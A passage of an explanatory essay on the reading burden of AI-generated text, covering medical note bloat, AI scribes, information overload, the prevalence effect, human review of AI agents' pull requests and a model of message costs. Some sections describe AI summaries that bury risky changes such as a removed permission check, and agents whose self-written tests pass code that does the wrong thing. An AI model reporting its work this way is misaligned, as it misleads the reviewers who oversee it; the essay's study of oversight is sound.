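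The habit also spread to sentences that the training hadn't covered, such as "I was sure the door was locked" without "that". Of four unrelated grammatical constructions, only one shifted ("the old house's roof" in place of "the roof of the old house"), and only when nothing held the model to its original behaviour.

The experiment shows that penalizing length can change a model's grammar even when nobody asks for terse writing. It doesn't establish whether this happened to commercial models, which are much larger and go through many other kinds of training. Dropping "that" is also a mild form of compression, and it doesn't explain why a model would write that a conversation is "eating its own tail."

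Commercial models can improve. Claude Opus 5.5 used hard constructions less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and for eight of the differences the margins of error didn't overlap. Both models worked from the same ten conversation topics, five programming projects and seven essay questions, so the improvement could be larger or smaller on other tasks.

Clark and colleagues found that recent models write more of the things that can make reading hard, but they didn't test any readers, so their counts don't show how much time or understanding readers lose. A construction that slows people down on average may be harmless in a particular sentence. Few adults would stumble over "the job you hate", for example.

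### When people read AI text

A few studies have measured people reading both AI-written and human-written text. In their summary of this research, Prajod and colleagues report that mental load is generally higher with AI text. In one eye-tracking experiment, people's eyes rested longer on AI-written texts than on human-written ones. Standard readability scores didn't explain the difference, which the experimenters attributed to subtle differences in style.

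In another study, people could barely tell AI articles from human ones. Software that analysed their eye movements and bodily responses did better at identifying which kind they had been reading. This suggests that people process the two kinds of text differently without noticing, but it doesn't necessarily mean that AI text is harder to read.

Prajod and colleagues studied labels, but their figures for unlabelled articles also allow a comparison between two kinds of ChatGPT text. ChatGPT produced two versions of each of six news stories, one with very small changes and one newly written from the original. On the Flesch scale, which uses sentence length and syllable counts and gives easier text a higher score, the new versions averaged 26 and the lightly edited ones 40. Yet readers looked at the new versions for an average of 52.5 seconds and the edited ones for 54.4, and rated them about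 equally demanding, at 9.5 and 8.9 out of 30.

The researchers didn't test this difference statistically, and only 30 people provided eye-tracking data. Still, the result is a reason for caution about readability formulas, because a large gap in predicted difficulty came with no extra reading time.

By contrast, Czech speakers who compared short extracts for Milička and colleagues usually judged GPT-4o's easier to read than the human ones. Readers can also look longer at a text for reasons other than difficulty, as they did when a vague label made them suspicious. The evidence from real readers is therefore mixed, and most of it comes from short texts by older models.

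### Too long and too dense

People complain that AI text is padded and also that it is compressed. A document can be both, because length depends largely on how many points the writer includes, while density depends on how the writer words each one. For example, Clark and colleagues stopped a programming session early if a model's replies to the user reached about 8,000 tokens in total. Only Opus 5 reached this limit, in three of its five sessions. It also used more hard constructions than its successor.

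Training could produce this combination. The small Qwen model was rewarded only if its sentence included every phrase from the list, so it could save tokens only on grammar. A chatbot whose training rewards both complete answers and low word counts may similarly include every point and compress its sentences. This is a guess about commercial models, but it fits both complaints.

So far, the measured differences in length are much larger than those in effort per word. A 200-word update at 230 milliseconds a word takes 46 seconds to read. Tripling its length raises that to 138 seconds. Making every word 1.5% slower to read as well, as predicted for news rewrites, adds only two more seconds. But reading time understates how hard a dense sentence is, because a reader may finish it in a few seconds and still not know what it means.

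The two faults also need opposite fixes. A software team's update might list twelve checks, eleven of which passed, and describe the twelfth as a "post-migration queue drain latency regression". Deleting the eleven that passed would make the update much shorter, but the description of the twelfth needs to be longer, because most readers won't understand that messages have been taking longer to leave the queue since the move to the new system.

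## What happened when copying made medical notes cheap to write?

Electronic health records are probably the best-documented earlier case of text suddenly becoming easy to produce. In 2009 the US Congress passed a law that offered hospitals and doctors money to move from paper to computers. The resulting programme increased hospitals' use of electronic records eightfold in six years, according to *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol, 2019). Doctors write a progress note at each visit, or each day in hospital, to record how the patient is doing and what should happen next. With the new systems they could fill most of a note in a few clicks.

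### How a note gets longer

Copy-paste copies text from an old note into a new one. Templates supply headings and standard wording, such as a list of normal examination findings. Automatic import adds medication lists, vital signs and test results from elsewhere in the record. All three save typing, but someone still has to read the note to decide what to delete.

In *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021) report that doctors at two teaching hospitals in Seattle commonly copied one day's assessment and plan into the next day's note and then added to it. (This is Thomas Payne, a physician, not the Payne who studied skimming.) If a doctor starts with 300 words and adds 100 a day without deleting any, the sixth note has 800 words, of which 100 are new.

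Doctors also had reasons to keep everything. American insurers pay according to the level of care documented in the note, so a fuller note can support a larger bill. Doctors sometimes write defensively, in case their decisions are questioned later. Colicchio and colleagues point out that American notes are significantly longer than those in other developed countries, which suggests that computers aren't the whole explanation. Copying can also create legal problems. In one Seattle note, a doctor had copied the entire history section from the day before, and a reviewer marked it as a fraud risk.

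### A decade of outpatient notes

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) measured how notes grew at Oregon Health & Science University, a large academic medical centre in Portland. The study covered 2.7 million notes written by 6,228 authors in 46 specialties between 2009 and 2018.

A note's redundancy was the share of its words that appeared in exactly the same order in the same author's previous note about that patient. About 1.05 million notes had a suitable earlier note for comparison.

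| | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 401 words | 642 words |
| Median redundancy | 47.9% | 58.8% |
| Repeated words (length × redundancy) | about 192 | about 377 |
| New words | about 209 | about 265 |

The median note grew by 60%, and its redundancy rose by 11 percentage points. In 38 of the 46 specialties, more than half of the median note in 2018 repeated the previous one. The last two rows are rough because they come from multiplying medians from different sets of notes, but they suggest that about three-quarters of the extra words were repetition. Doctors also wrote somewhat more new text.

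Whether the repetition is padding depends on the reader. A doctor who saw the patient last month can skip repeated text that a doctor meeting the patient for the first time may need. Rule and colleagues' measure doesn't account for this difference.

In 2018 doctors typed 29% of the text in the average note, 15% was copied, and 56% came from templates. Banning copy-paste would therefore have left most of the ready-made text in place. Notes with more copied or templated text were longer and more redundant.

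Notes for visits billed at the second-highest level were 28% longer than notes for visits one level below. This fits the billing explanation, but visits billed at higher levels are often more complicated too. Newer staff also wrote longer notes. Rule and colleagues' model predicts that someone who joined in 2018 would write notes 26% longer than a similar colleague who joined in 2005. The researchers don't know why, but perhaps people who had learned to write notes by hand kept some of their old habits.

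The growth could have been avoided. Rule and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals in which trainee doctors wrote shorter and better notes after receiving a standard template and some teaching. The US government also relaxed its documentation rules for outpatient visits in 2019 and 2021, too late to affect these figures.

### Who reads the notes?

Payne and colleagues analysed 4,938 notes from 1,000 hospital admissions in 2016 and 2017. The notes averaged 886 words, and the median note was 66% similar to the one from the day before. A random sample of 250 notes had 16 views each on average, from nurses, doctors, administrators and others.

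Doctors were more likely to open notes that other doctors had signed before noon, but 29% of all notes were signed after 4 p.m. Nurses opened notes at about the same rate whenever the doctor signed them, probably because some nurses work at night.

Readers also wanted different parts of the notes, which made the notes hard to shorten. In focus groups, nurses and therapists preferred detailed notes, which helped them explain the plan to families, but wanted the laboratory and radiology sections removed. Hospital leaders thought the medication list should stay. Some authors used notes mainly to remind themselves what to do next.

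Outpatient doctors may open far fewer notes. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) covered 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic at the same Oregon centre. In 51.6% of visits, the ophthalmologist opened no note from an earlier eye-clinic visit. Technicians and other support staff opened none in 30.5%.

The ophthalmologists could still learn about their patients without opening earlier notes. Support staff usually reviewed the record and started the new note, and templates could pull information into it from elsewhere. The access logs may also have missed information that doctors saw on summary screens. Still, the clinic's doctors often didn't open its notes at the next visit.

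Doctors give some parts of a note much more attention than others. *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?* (Brown, Marquard and colleagues, 2014) tracked the eyes of ten hospital doctors as each read three notes and then briefed an imaginary colleague. The doctors spent the most time on the "Impression and Plan" section and read it slowly. Only 9% of what they told the colleague came from outside that section. They read quickly through medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results, even when those sections were longer.

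The result shows how experienced readers cope with bloated documents that have a fixed layout, though ten doctors is a small sample and a spoken briefing naturally concentrates on the plan. In most notes the plan comes after the test results, so these doctors knew which heading to look for and weren't just favouring the beginning, as skimmers often do.

### Did longer notes harm patients?

There is good evidence that notes became longer and more repetitive, but much less evidence of how often this harmed anyone. Rule and colleagues didn't link the notes they studied to patients' health. Colicchio and colleagues connect bloated records with delayed and incorrect decisions, but their paper is a commentary on others' research and doesn't estimate how common such decisions are.

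*Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient whose admission note said that they would receive heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Staff copied this statement into the notes for four days in a row, which made it look as though someone had already dealt with the problem, but nobody ordered the drug. The patient later returned to hospital with a clot in the lungs.

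Payne and colleagues studied how often copying was risky. A physician compared 88 notes with the previous day's note and judged that the copied text in 23 of them carried "minimal" or "some" risk. One note still listed surgery for "today", although it had been planned for the day before. Another included a plan for an MRI scan whose results already appeared elsewhere in the same note. The physician found no examples of major risk, but was judging what could go wrong rather than counting injured patients, and a sample of 88 could easily miss a rare but serious error.

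### What AI scribes have changed so far

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to check. AI scribes have spread quickly. *Beyond human ears* cites an American health system where more than 7,000 physicians used them in 2.5 million consultations over 14 months.

AI scribes save less time than some advertising suggested. Microsoft claimed that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved five minutes per consultation. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares that claim with a study of 332 physicians using a competitor's product, who saved 57 seconds per note. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial of 238 physicians, those with access to another scribe, Nabla, spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while those with DAX showed no significant change. Both groups used their scribe in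 only about a third of visits, so the savings may have been larger in the visits where they used it.

The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments, but their total time on the record system fell by only 13 minutes, and their after-hours work didn't change significantly. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other tasks, such as checking documentation for accuracy.

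AI scribes haven't had a consistent effect on note length. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 clinicians before and after they started using one. Time spent on notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment, while progress notes grew by about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. The study had no control group, so something else could have caused part of the change.

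Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, found the opposite. In 10,344 emergency visits, using a scribe was associated with 73 seconds less documentation time and notes that were 690 characters shorter. Doctors chose when to use the scribe and tended to use it for younger, less seriously ill patients. The researchers adjusted for age and severity, but they may have missed other things that made those visits simpler.

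Doctors also differ in how they edit the drafts. At a telehealth company, the scribe's drafts of the section on the history of the patient's illness were 4% longer than the versions clinicians submitted. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) interprets this as editing for conciseness. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted none. Those drafts had a median of 168 words, so there was less to cut. One clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* shortens the drafts but is glad of the extra detail: "I would rather remove extra information than overlook something important."

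These studies measured the time spent writing notes but not the time spent reading them. At six characters a word and 250 words a minute, the extra 278 characters in Stults and colleagues' notes would take roughly 11 seconds to read. The writer saved 54 seconds, so five people reading the whole note would together spend about as much extra time as the writer saved. The emergency notes would save each person who read them in full about 28 seconds. Doctors skim, so the real increases and savings in reading time are probably smaller. But reading already takes outpatient clinicians close to 80 minutes a day, by one estimate in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*.

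A note's length is also a poor guide to its quality. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. Reviewers rated the AI versions more thorough (4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.94) and better organised, but slightly less accurate (4.67 compared with 4.83). With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

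AI scribes may reduce copying. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied 14 emergency departments and found copied text in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of other notes. This makes sense, because a scribe drafts from the current conversation rather than an earlier note. Clinicians spent about as long editing AI-assisted notes as other notes.

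### How far the comparison with AI documents goes

Health records show that when adding text becomes easier than removing it, documents can grow for years even though many readers complain. They also show that readers adapt by going straight to the part they need. An office worker can do this with a generated report only if its headings are as predictable as a medical note's.

One advantage of copied text for readers is that software can find it. A program can compare today's note with yesterday's and grey out every sentence that matches. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which a prototype that highlighted new information saved clinicians time.

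Finding new information is harder when the wording changes. Zhang and colleagues built software that compared pairs of words in a note with those in the patient's earlier notes. The best version found 87% of the new statements that human reviewers had marked, but only 62% of the statements it flagged were new. At those rates, for every 100 new statements, it would flag about 140 statements, including 53 that weren't new, and miss 13 new ones. Accounting for words that can mean the same thing, such as "heart" and "cardiac", barely helped.

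Exact matching misses repetition when the wording changes. If an AI system writes "admitted on Sunday with chest pain" on Monday and "came into hospital on Sunday because her chest hurt" on Tuesday, exact matching would count most of the second sentence as new. Current language models should detect such paraphrases much better than software from 2017, but deciding what is new still requires judgement. The four medical students who marked the notes for Zhang and colleagues agreed on only 68% of statements.

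Errors in copied and generated text also differ. A copied sentence was often true when someone first wrote it, as with the operation planned for "today", and a reader who doubts it can search earlier notes for where it first appeared. A generated sentence may never have been true, and there may be no earlier version to check it against.

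## How well do readers find the few lines that matter in a long document?

Hospital doctors can go straight to the plan in a long progress note because they know which heading to look for. Someone reading an unfamiliar report has to find the important lines without that help. They must read enough of each paragraph to know whether they can safely ignore it, so even the unimportant paragraphs take time and attention.

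The lines that matter are harder to find because people can keep only a few things in mind at once, and a sentence on page nine may matter only because of a figure on page two. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, add that heavy information load can confuse people, make it harder to set priorities and interfere with their recall of what they read earlier.

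The accounting researcher Iselin argued in 1996 that relevant information improves a decision until there is too much to handle, but irrelevant information makes it worse from the first item, because the decision-maker has to filter it out.

### Do decisions get worse as information grows?

Eppler and Mengis reviewed 97 articles on information overload from accounting, marketing, organisation science and information systems. By the classic definition they give, overload occurs when

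processing required > processing capacity

Time is one way to measure both how much reading a decision requires and how much the reader can do. By that measure, a manager with one hour to prepare for a decision that needs three hours of reading is overloaded.

Eppler and Mengis also describe how researchers in several fields have reported that decisions improve with more information up to a point, then quickly get worse. They call this upside-down U curve controversial but "finally confirmed", which seems too strong. Their graph has no numbers on either axis, so a manager can't use it to work out how many pages are too many.

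The early research behind the curve also measured how elaborate plans were, rather than whether they were good. In 1965 Streufert and Schroder had groups play a tactical game about invading an island and varied how much information the groups received. As the information increased, the number of decisions that built on one another rose and then fell.

Later experiments scored the decisions themselves. Handzic (2001), in *Does More Information Lead to Better Informing?*, asked 28 graduate students in Sydney to play the production manager of a dairy selling ice cream at Bondi Beach. Each student decided 30 times how much to make for the next day, and making too much cost as much as making too little. Half of the students had information on temperature, sunshine and the number of visitors, which all affect demand. The other half had information on only one of these. The additional information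 was useful, since a statistical formula explained 66% of the variation in sales with one factor and 87% with all three.

Handzic compared the students with a manager who simply makes as much as the dairy sold that day. Students with one factor made errors averaging 94% of that manager's. Those with three averaged 115%, so they would have done better to ignore all three factors, even though the information was good.

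This evidence is weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated 840 decisions as independent, although they came from only 28 people, so a few people who played badly could have produced the difference. Three factors are also not much information, so the students probably had trouble combining the numbers rather than finding them.

The earlier results that Handzic reviews are mixed. More information helped people predict baseball results. Loan officers predicted bankruptcies better with a moderate amount of information than with a little, but a large amount brought no such gain. In an experiment on clinical judgement, more information made people more confident but not more accurate.

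Hwang, Lin and Lin (1999), in *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, pooled 31 experiments on predicting bankruptcy and found that either more varied or more repetitive information could reduce accuracy. *Dealing with information overload*, a 2023 review, reports that some studies link more information to more overload and others link it to less. It suggests that overload depends on the information's relevance and complexity as well as its quantity, and on people's resources and ability to manage it. More text can therefore make decisions worse, but not at any fixed length.

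### When repetition hurts and when it helps

The redundancy effect is the finding that people can learn less when teaching materials give them the same information twice. For example, a labelled diagram of the heart may show how blood flows through it. If a paragraph beside the diagram describes the same route, the student has to read the paragraph and compare it with the diagram to find out that it adds nothing. Cognitive load theory, which explains learning by the limits of working memory, predicts that this extra work leaves less working memory for understanding the heart.

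The evidence is more mixed than the theory suggests. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* (Trypke, Stebner and Wirth, 2023) reviewed 63 studies and separated repeated content from competition between formats. Adding written text to pictures tended to hurt learning, because people have to look at both, while adding it to a spoken explanation tended to help. Repeating content also had positive effects, depending on what learners already knew. In one experiment, short written keywords beside a narration helped learning, but a full written copy of the narration hurt it.

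*The expertise reversal effect* (2011) describes numerous experiments in which leaving out redundant material was best for some learners but not others, depending on their expertise, so a paragraph that helps a beginner may get in an expert's way.

These studies don't directly test a report that states its conclusion four times. All four arrangements in Trypke and colleagues' review combine different formats, such as pictures with text or text with speech. The bankruptcy experiments aren't a perfect match either, because "repeated" information in accounting research can mean the same measure for another year. Handzic describes an experiment on forecasting company earnings that comes closer. In it, redundant information made people more confident but less accurate.

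Skimmers may still benefit from repetition. Suppose someone reads 40% of a report's passages, chosen at random. They have a 40% chance of seeing a warning that appears once. If it appears in three places, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 78%

But a person who reads every word has to read the warning three times, so repetition makes most sense for the few points that no reader should miss.

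### Why people miss rare things

Important lines are also hard to find because they are rare. In studies of visual search, people looking for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss it more often when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Wolfe and colleagues were the first to test in a laboratory search task whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their study missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Other laboratory studies have found higher miss rates. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of searches or fewer.

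At the rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people doing 1,000 searches would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets are common and three of ten when they are rare. But if nobody reports a target that isn't there, "nothing here" is wrong about 0.3% of the time when targets are rare, compared with 6.5% when they are common. Someone who searches carelessly for rare targets will therefore nearly always be right, which makes the carelessness hard to notice.

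People who rarely see a target may miss it because they need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a shift in the searcher's criterion, the same kind of bias that made skimmers lean towards answering "true". Drifting attention may matter more. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to drifting attention.

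Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research showing it in radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers watching for hazards. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one, which mixed in short bursts of common targets and told people whether they were right, helped them find more rare targets. It also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

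### Does the prevalence effect apply to reading?

Researchers have found the effect with simple lines, single letters, road hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and images of skin lesions. None of these tasks involves reading sentences. People can recognise a letter by its shape, but they have to understand a contract to find a mistake in it.

Screening does resemble reading in that the material stays in view until the person moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that this is true of mammograms, whereas older vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. Both the radiologist and the reader therefore have to decide when they have looked long enough.

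Unlike a baggage screener, who knows what a knife looks like, a person reading a report may not know what kind of problem to look for, and a false sentence can look just like a true one. Readers may therefore miss even more than screeners do. On the other hand, they can use headings and a search box to go straight to the right section. Rare problems in text are probably easier to miss than common ones, but we can't tell how much easier from the 7% and 30% figures.

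### The clause about first-born children

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, is a well-known test of whether people read terms of service. The participants were 543 undergraduates who believed they were signing up for a social network called NameDrop. The network was fictitious, and the researchers had planted clauses in its terms that no sensible person would accept. One said the network would share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers. Another, which Sovern quotes in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, required users to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network.

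According to IBTimes UK, 74% of participants chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. All participants saw the terms of service, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them, enough to read about 210 words at an ordinary speed. Ninety-three percent agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses. Those who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who agreed. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also found that people who felt more overloaded by information were less likely to read terms of service.

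The 98% figure mostly reflects a decision not to read, so it doesn't measure how often people overlook a strange clause while reading the text around it. The decision was fairly sensible, since students can't negotiate with a social network and may reasonably have assumed that no court would take their children away. An employee whose job is to check a document has much stronger reasons to read it.

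### Who reads the code that AI systems write?

Programmers provide the best evidence on how people check AI work by reading it, because their tools record what they do. On GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request. Other people can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve it before someone merges it into the program. AI coding agents now write whole pull requests, including the description of the change.

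*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. But some projects rarely review any pull requests, so a fairer comparison uses only projects with both agent-written and human-written ones.

| Pull requests in the same projects | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
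| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |

(The last two rows are calculated from Duma and colleagues' counts.)

In these projects, people took part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as human ones, but about 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on human ones. The remaining comments include remarks such as "thanks", so a recorded review doesn't prove that anyone read the code carefully. Someone may also read every line and leave no comment.

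Other studies give very different figures because they count different things. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests produced by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Among pull requests that an AI system wrote alone and developers closed without merging, only 1.3% had no review or comment. One explanation could be that colleagues trust a person who has already worked on the code.

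Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed projects over time and found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, the normal level for human pull requests. But in 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

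### Do longer changes get less scrutiny?

When people do review AI code, they sometimes spend more effort on it than on human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code was AI-generated. It also cites an analysis of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests. The comments often concerned documentation, style, testing and security as well as whether the code worked.

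Scrutiny per line of code appears to be falling. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the number of human comments per thousand lines declined over time in merged pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author. By this measure, two comments on a 100-line change amount to 20 per thousand lines, while two on a 1,000-line change amount to only two.

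Longer changes could produce this decline even if reviewers worked as hard as before. Cleaner code would also reduce comments, and the count included automatically generated files, which people have little reason to read. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier research found that the size of a change affects reviewers' workload and how well they detect defects. But the studies of AI code described here measure comments, approvals and waiting times, not how many defects reviewers miss as a change gets longer.

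### Do reviewers become less careful?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens as the same people review more AI code. They studied 400 reviewers who wrote 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over about seven months.

| | First tenth of a reviewer's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
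| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The typical pull request didn't get shorter. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think work was piling up and people were inspecting it less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, reports a similar rise in approval and a change over time in the language of individual reviewers' comments.

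A simpler explanation is that the agents improved. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if every reviewer remained careful. Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in comments suggests carelessness, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the number of comments also depends on how many problems the code has, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

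Agarwal and colleagues found that more agent pull requests were getting a human review, which appears to contradict this trend. Both could be true if more changes get some review while each review becomes lighter.

If AI code is improving, faults become rarer, and because of the prevalence effect reviewers may miss a larger share of those that remain. The total number of missed faults could still fall, as it does in the visual-search example. That is good for most software, but less reassuring where a single fault could do serious harm.

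### How a true report can leave its reader uninformed

An entirely accurate report can still fail to show readers what matters. Breck describes AI-written summaries of pull requests that list what changed, what the AI split or merged, and which tests it added. They leave out why anyone wanted the change, how risky or urgent it is, and where the reviewer should look.

Suppose a summary accurately lists 30 changes, including "renamed two functions", "updated the date format" and "removed an unused permission check". If that check was the only thing stopping customers from seeing one another's invoices, giving every change the same space makes its removal look routine. The reviewer needed to read that line first, along with an explanation of the risk.

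Important information may also be spread across a document. A report might mention on page 3 that a test used last year's prices and on page 14 that prices have doubled since. Someone who reads 40% of the passages at random has a 16% chance of seeing both, and even someone who reads everything may not connect them.

Better descriptions seem to help, although the evidence is only observational. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) suggests that clearer organisation may help reviewers understand what a change is for. But simpler changes may also be easier to describe clearly, and developers still merged some poorly organised pull requests. Duma and colleagues cite research by Pirouzkhah and colleagues in which reviewers engaged more with descriptions that stated what feedback the author wanted. This takes only a sentence to write, and Breck says it is one of the things missing.

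### Letting software narrow the search

Reviewers don't have to find everything by reading. Automatic tests can run a program thousands of times, and other tools can check every line for known security mistakes. Exception reports do something similar for documents by leaving out whatever went as expected. If six of 406 deliveries arrived late, a warehouse manager may need to see only those six.

This reduces the amount of reading and makes important lines less rare in what remains. Suppose ten lines in a 1,000-line document matter, and that readers miss targets at the rates in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. A person who reads everything would find seven. If an automatic check flags nine of the ten along with nine harmless lines, half of the flagged lines matter, and the reader should find about 8.4. In general,

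share found = share the check flags × (1 − share the reader misses)

| What the reader sees | Lines to read | Important lines found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 1,000 | 7.0 |
| A check that flags nine important lines and nine harmless ones | 18 | 8.4 |
| A check that flags seven important lines and seven harmless ones | 14 | 6.5 |
| A check that flags nine important lines and 891 harmless ones | 900 | 6.3 |

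An imperfect check can beat reading everything, but it has to catch about three-quarters of the important lines with few false alarms. If it flags almost everything, important lines are as rare among the flagged lines as in the full document, and the reader is worse off because they never see the ones it missed. Nobody has shown that these miss rates apply to text, so the table illustrates the trade-off and doesn't predict results.

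Checks also work only for problems someone thought to check for. If an AI agent misunderstands a request and writes tests based on the same misunderstanding, its code can pass them all and still do the wrong thing. A person who knows what the customer asked for might notice the mistake after reading two sentences about the purpose of the change, which are the sentences Breck finds missing.

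## Who pays for documents that cost almost nothing to write?

A reviewer spends time reading an AI agent's 1,000-line change because of somebody else's decision. Economists call this an externality, a burden that falls on people other than the one who causes it. The usual example is factory smoke drifting over a neighbour's washing. Sending a document takes the reader's time, and it also hurts other senders, since a reader who opens it has less time for their documents.

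### Why people send too much

In *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, Van Zandt (2004) agrees with Simon that readers are the bottleneck and treats overload as the result of senders competing for their attention.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a reader has time to open *A* of the *M* messages that arrive, and can't tell beforehand which are worth opening. Each message then has a chance of *A*/*M* of being read. If the sender gains *v* from a message that gets read, and sending it costs *c*, the sender will send it whenever

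(*A* ÷ *M*) × *v* > *c*

As *c* approaches zero, almost any message that could do the sender some good passes this test. But another message doesn't give the reader any more time. It takes attention from the messages already there, whose average value to their senders is *v̄*, so the total benefit to all senders changes by

[*A* ÷ (*M* + 1)] × (*v* − *v̄*) − *c*

An extra message helps senders as a group only if it is better than the average message already in the pile, but an individual sender has a reason to send it whenever that is better than sending nothing.

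Readers can respond by opening fewer messages. *Information congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009) models junk mail, spam and telemarketing, with people deciding how much attention to give based on the average benefit of the messages they get. Suppose reading a report takes $15 worth of a manager's time, and a good report is worth $60 and a poor one nothing. If one report in five is good, the average report is worth $12, so the manager does best to open none of them. Raising the cost of sending can then increase reading, because it drives out the poor reports and makes the rest worth opening.

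*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) models a decision-maker with limited attention and finds that competing sources can overload that person and leave them knowing less. A single source may also overload the reader on purpose, much like Shubik's swindler, who hides behind footnotes.

### How a charge can leave senders better off

Suppose 20 teams report to one director, who has time to read 20 reports a week. Every week each team has one important report and four routine ones. All five cost nothing to produce, and the director can't tell them apart without reading them. A team gains $100 if the director reads its important report and $10 for each routine report the director reads.

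If every team sends everything, the director picks 20 of the 100 reports at random, and on average only four of them are important. Each team can expect 20% of $140, or $28.

If all the teams sent only their important reports, the director would read all 20 and each team would gain $100 instead of $28. But a team that adds one routine report gains another $4.76, while the other 19 teams together lose about $90, because the director now has to leave out one of the 21 reports. Each team therefore has a reason to send routine reports, and once they all do, each is back to gaining $28. A charge of $5 per report would prevent this, because adding the routine report would cost a team more than the $4.76 it gains.

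| | Sending is free | Sending costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 100 | 20 |
| Reports the director reads | 20 | 20 |
| Important reports among those | 4 | 20 |
| Expected gain per team, after any charge | $28 | $95 |

A charge on messages leaves the teams better off even if the money is destroyed. Van Zandt explains that the charge shifts screening from readers to senders, who already know what their messages contain. The working paper behind his article, also called *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, considers both surcharges on messages and auctions for readers' attention.

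The example works because the reports that matter most to the teams also matter most to the director, which often isn't the case. A software salesman who stands to earn $500 will pay $5 to send a useless pitch. A junior engineer who has noticed a fault may gain nothing from reporting it, so even a small charge would be a reason to keep quiet. In Anderson and de Palma's model, too, people can send too few messages or the wrong ones.

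These results are all deduced from assumptions, and much of the theory is about advertising. Unlike advertisers, colleagues deal with each other repeatedly, and most of them read documents as well as send them. This gives them some reason to limit what they send, but apparently that reason is not always strong enough.

### What workslop costs an office

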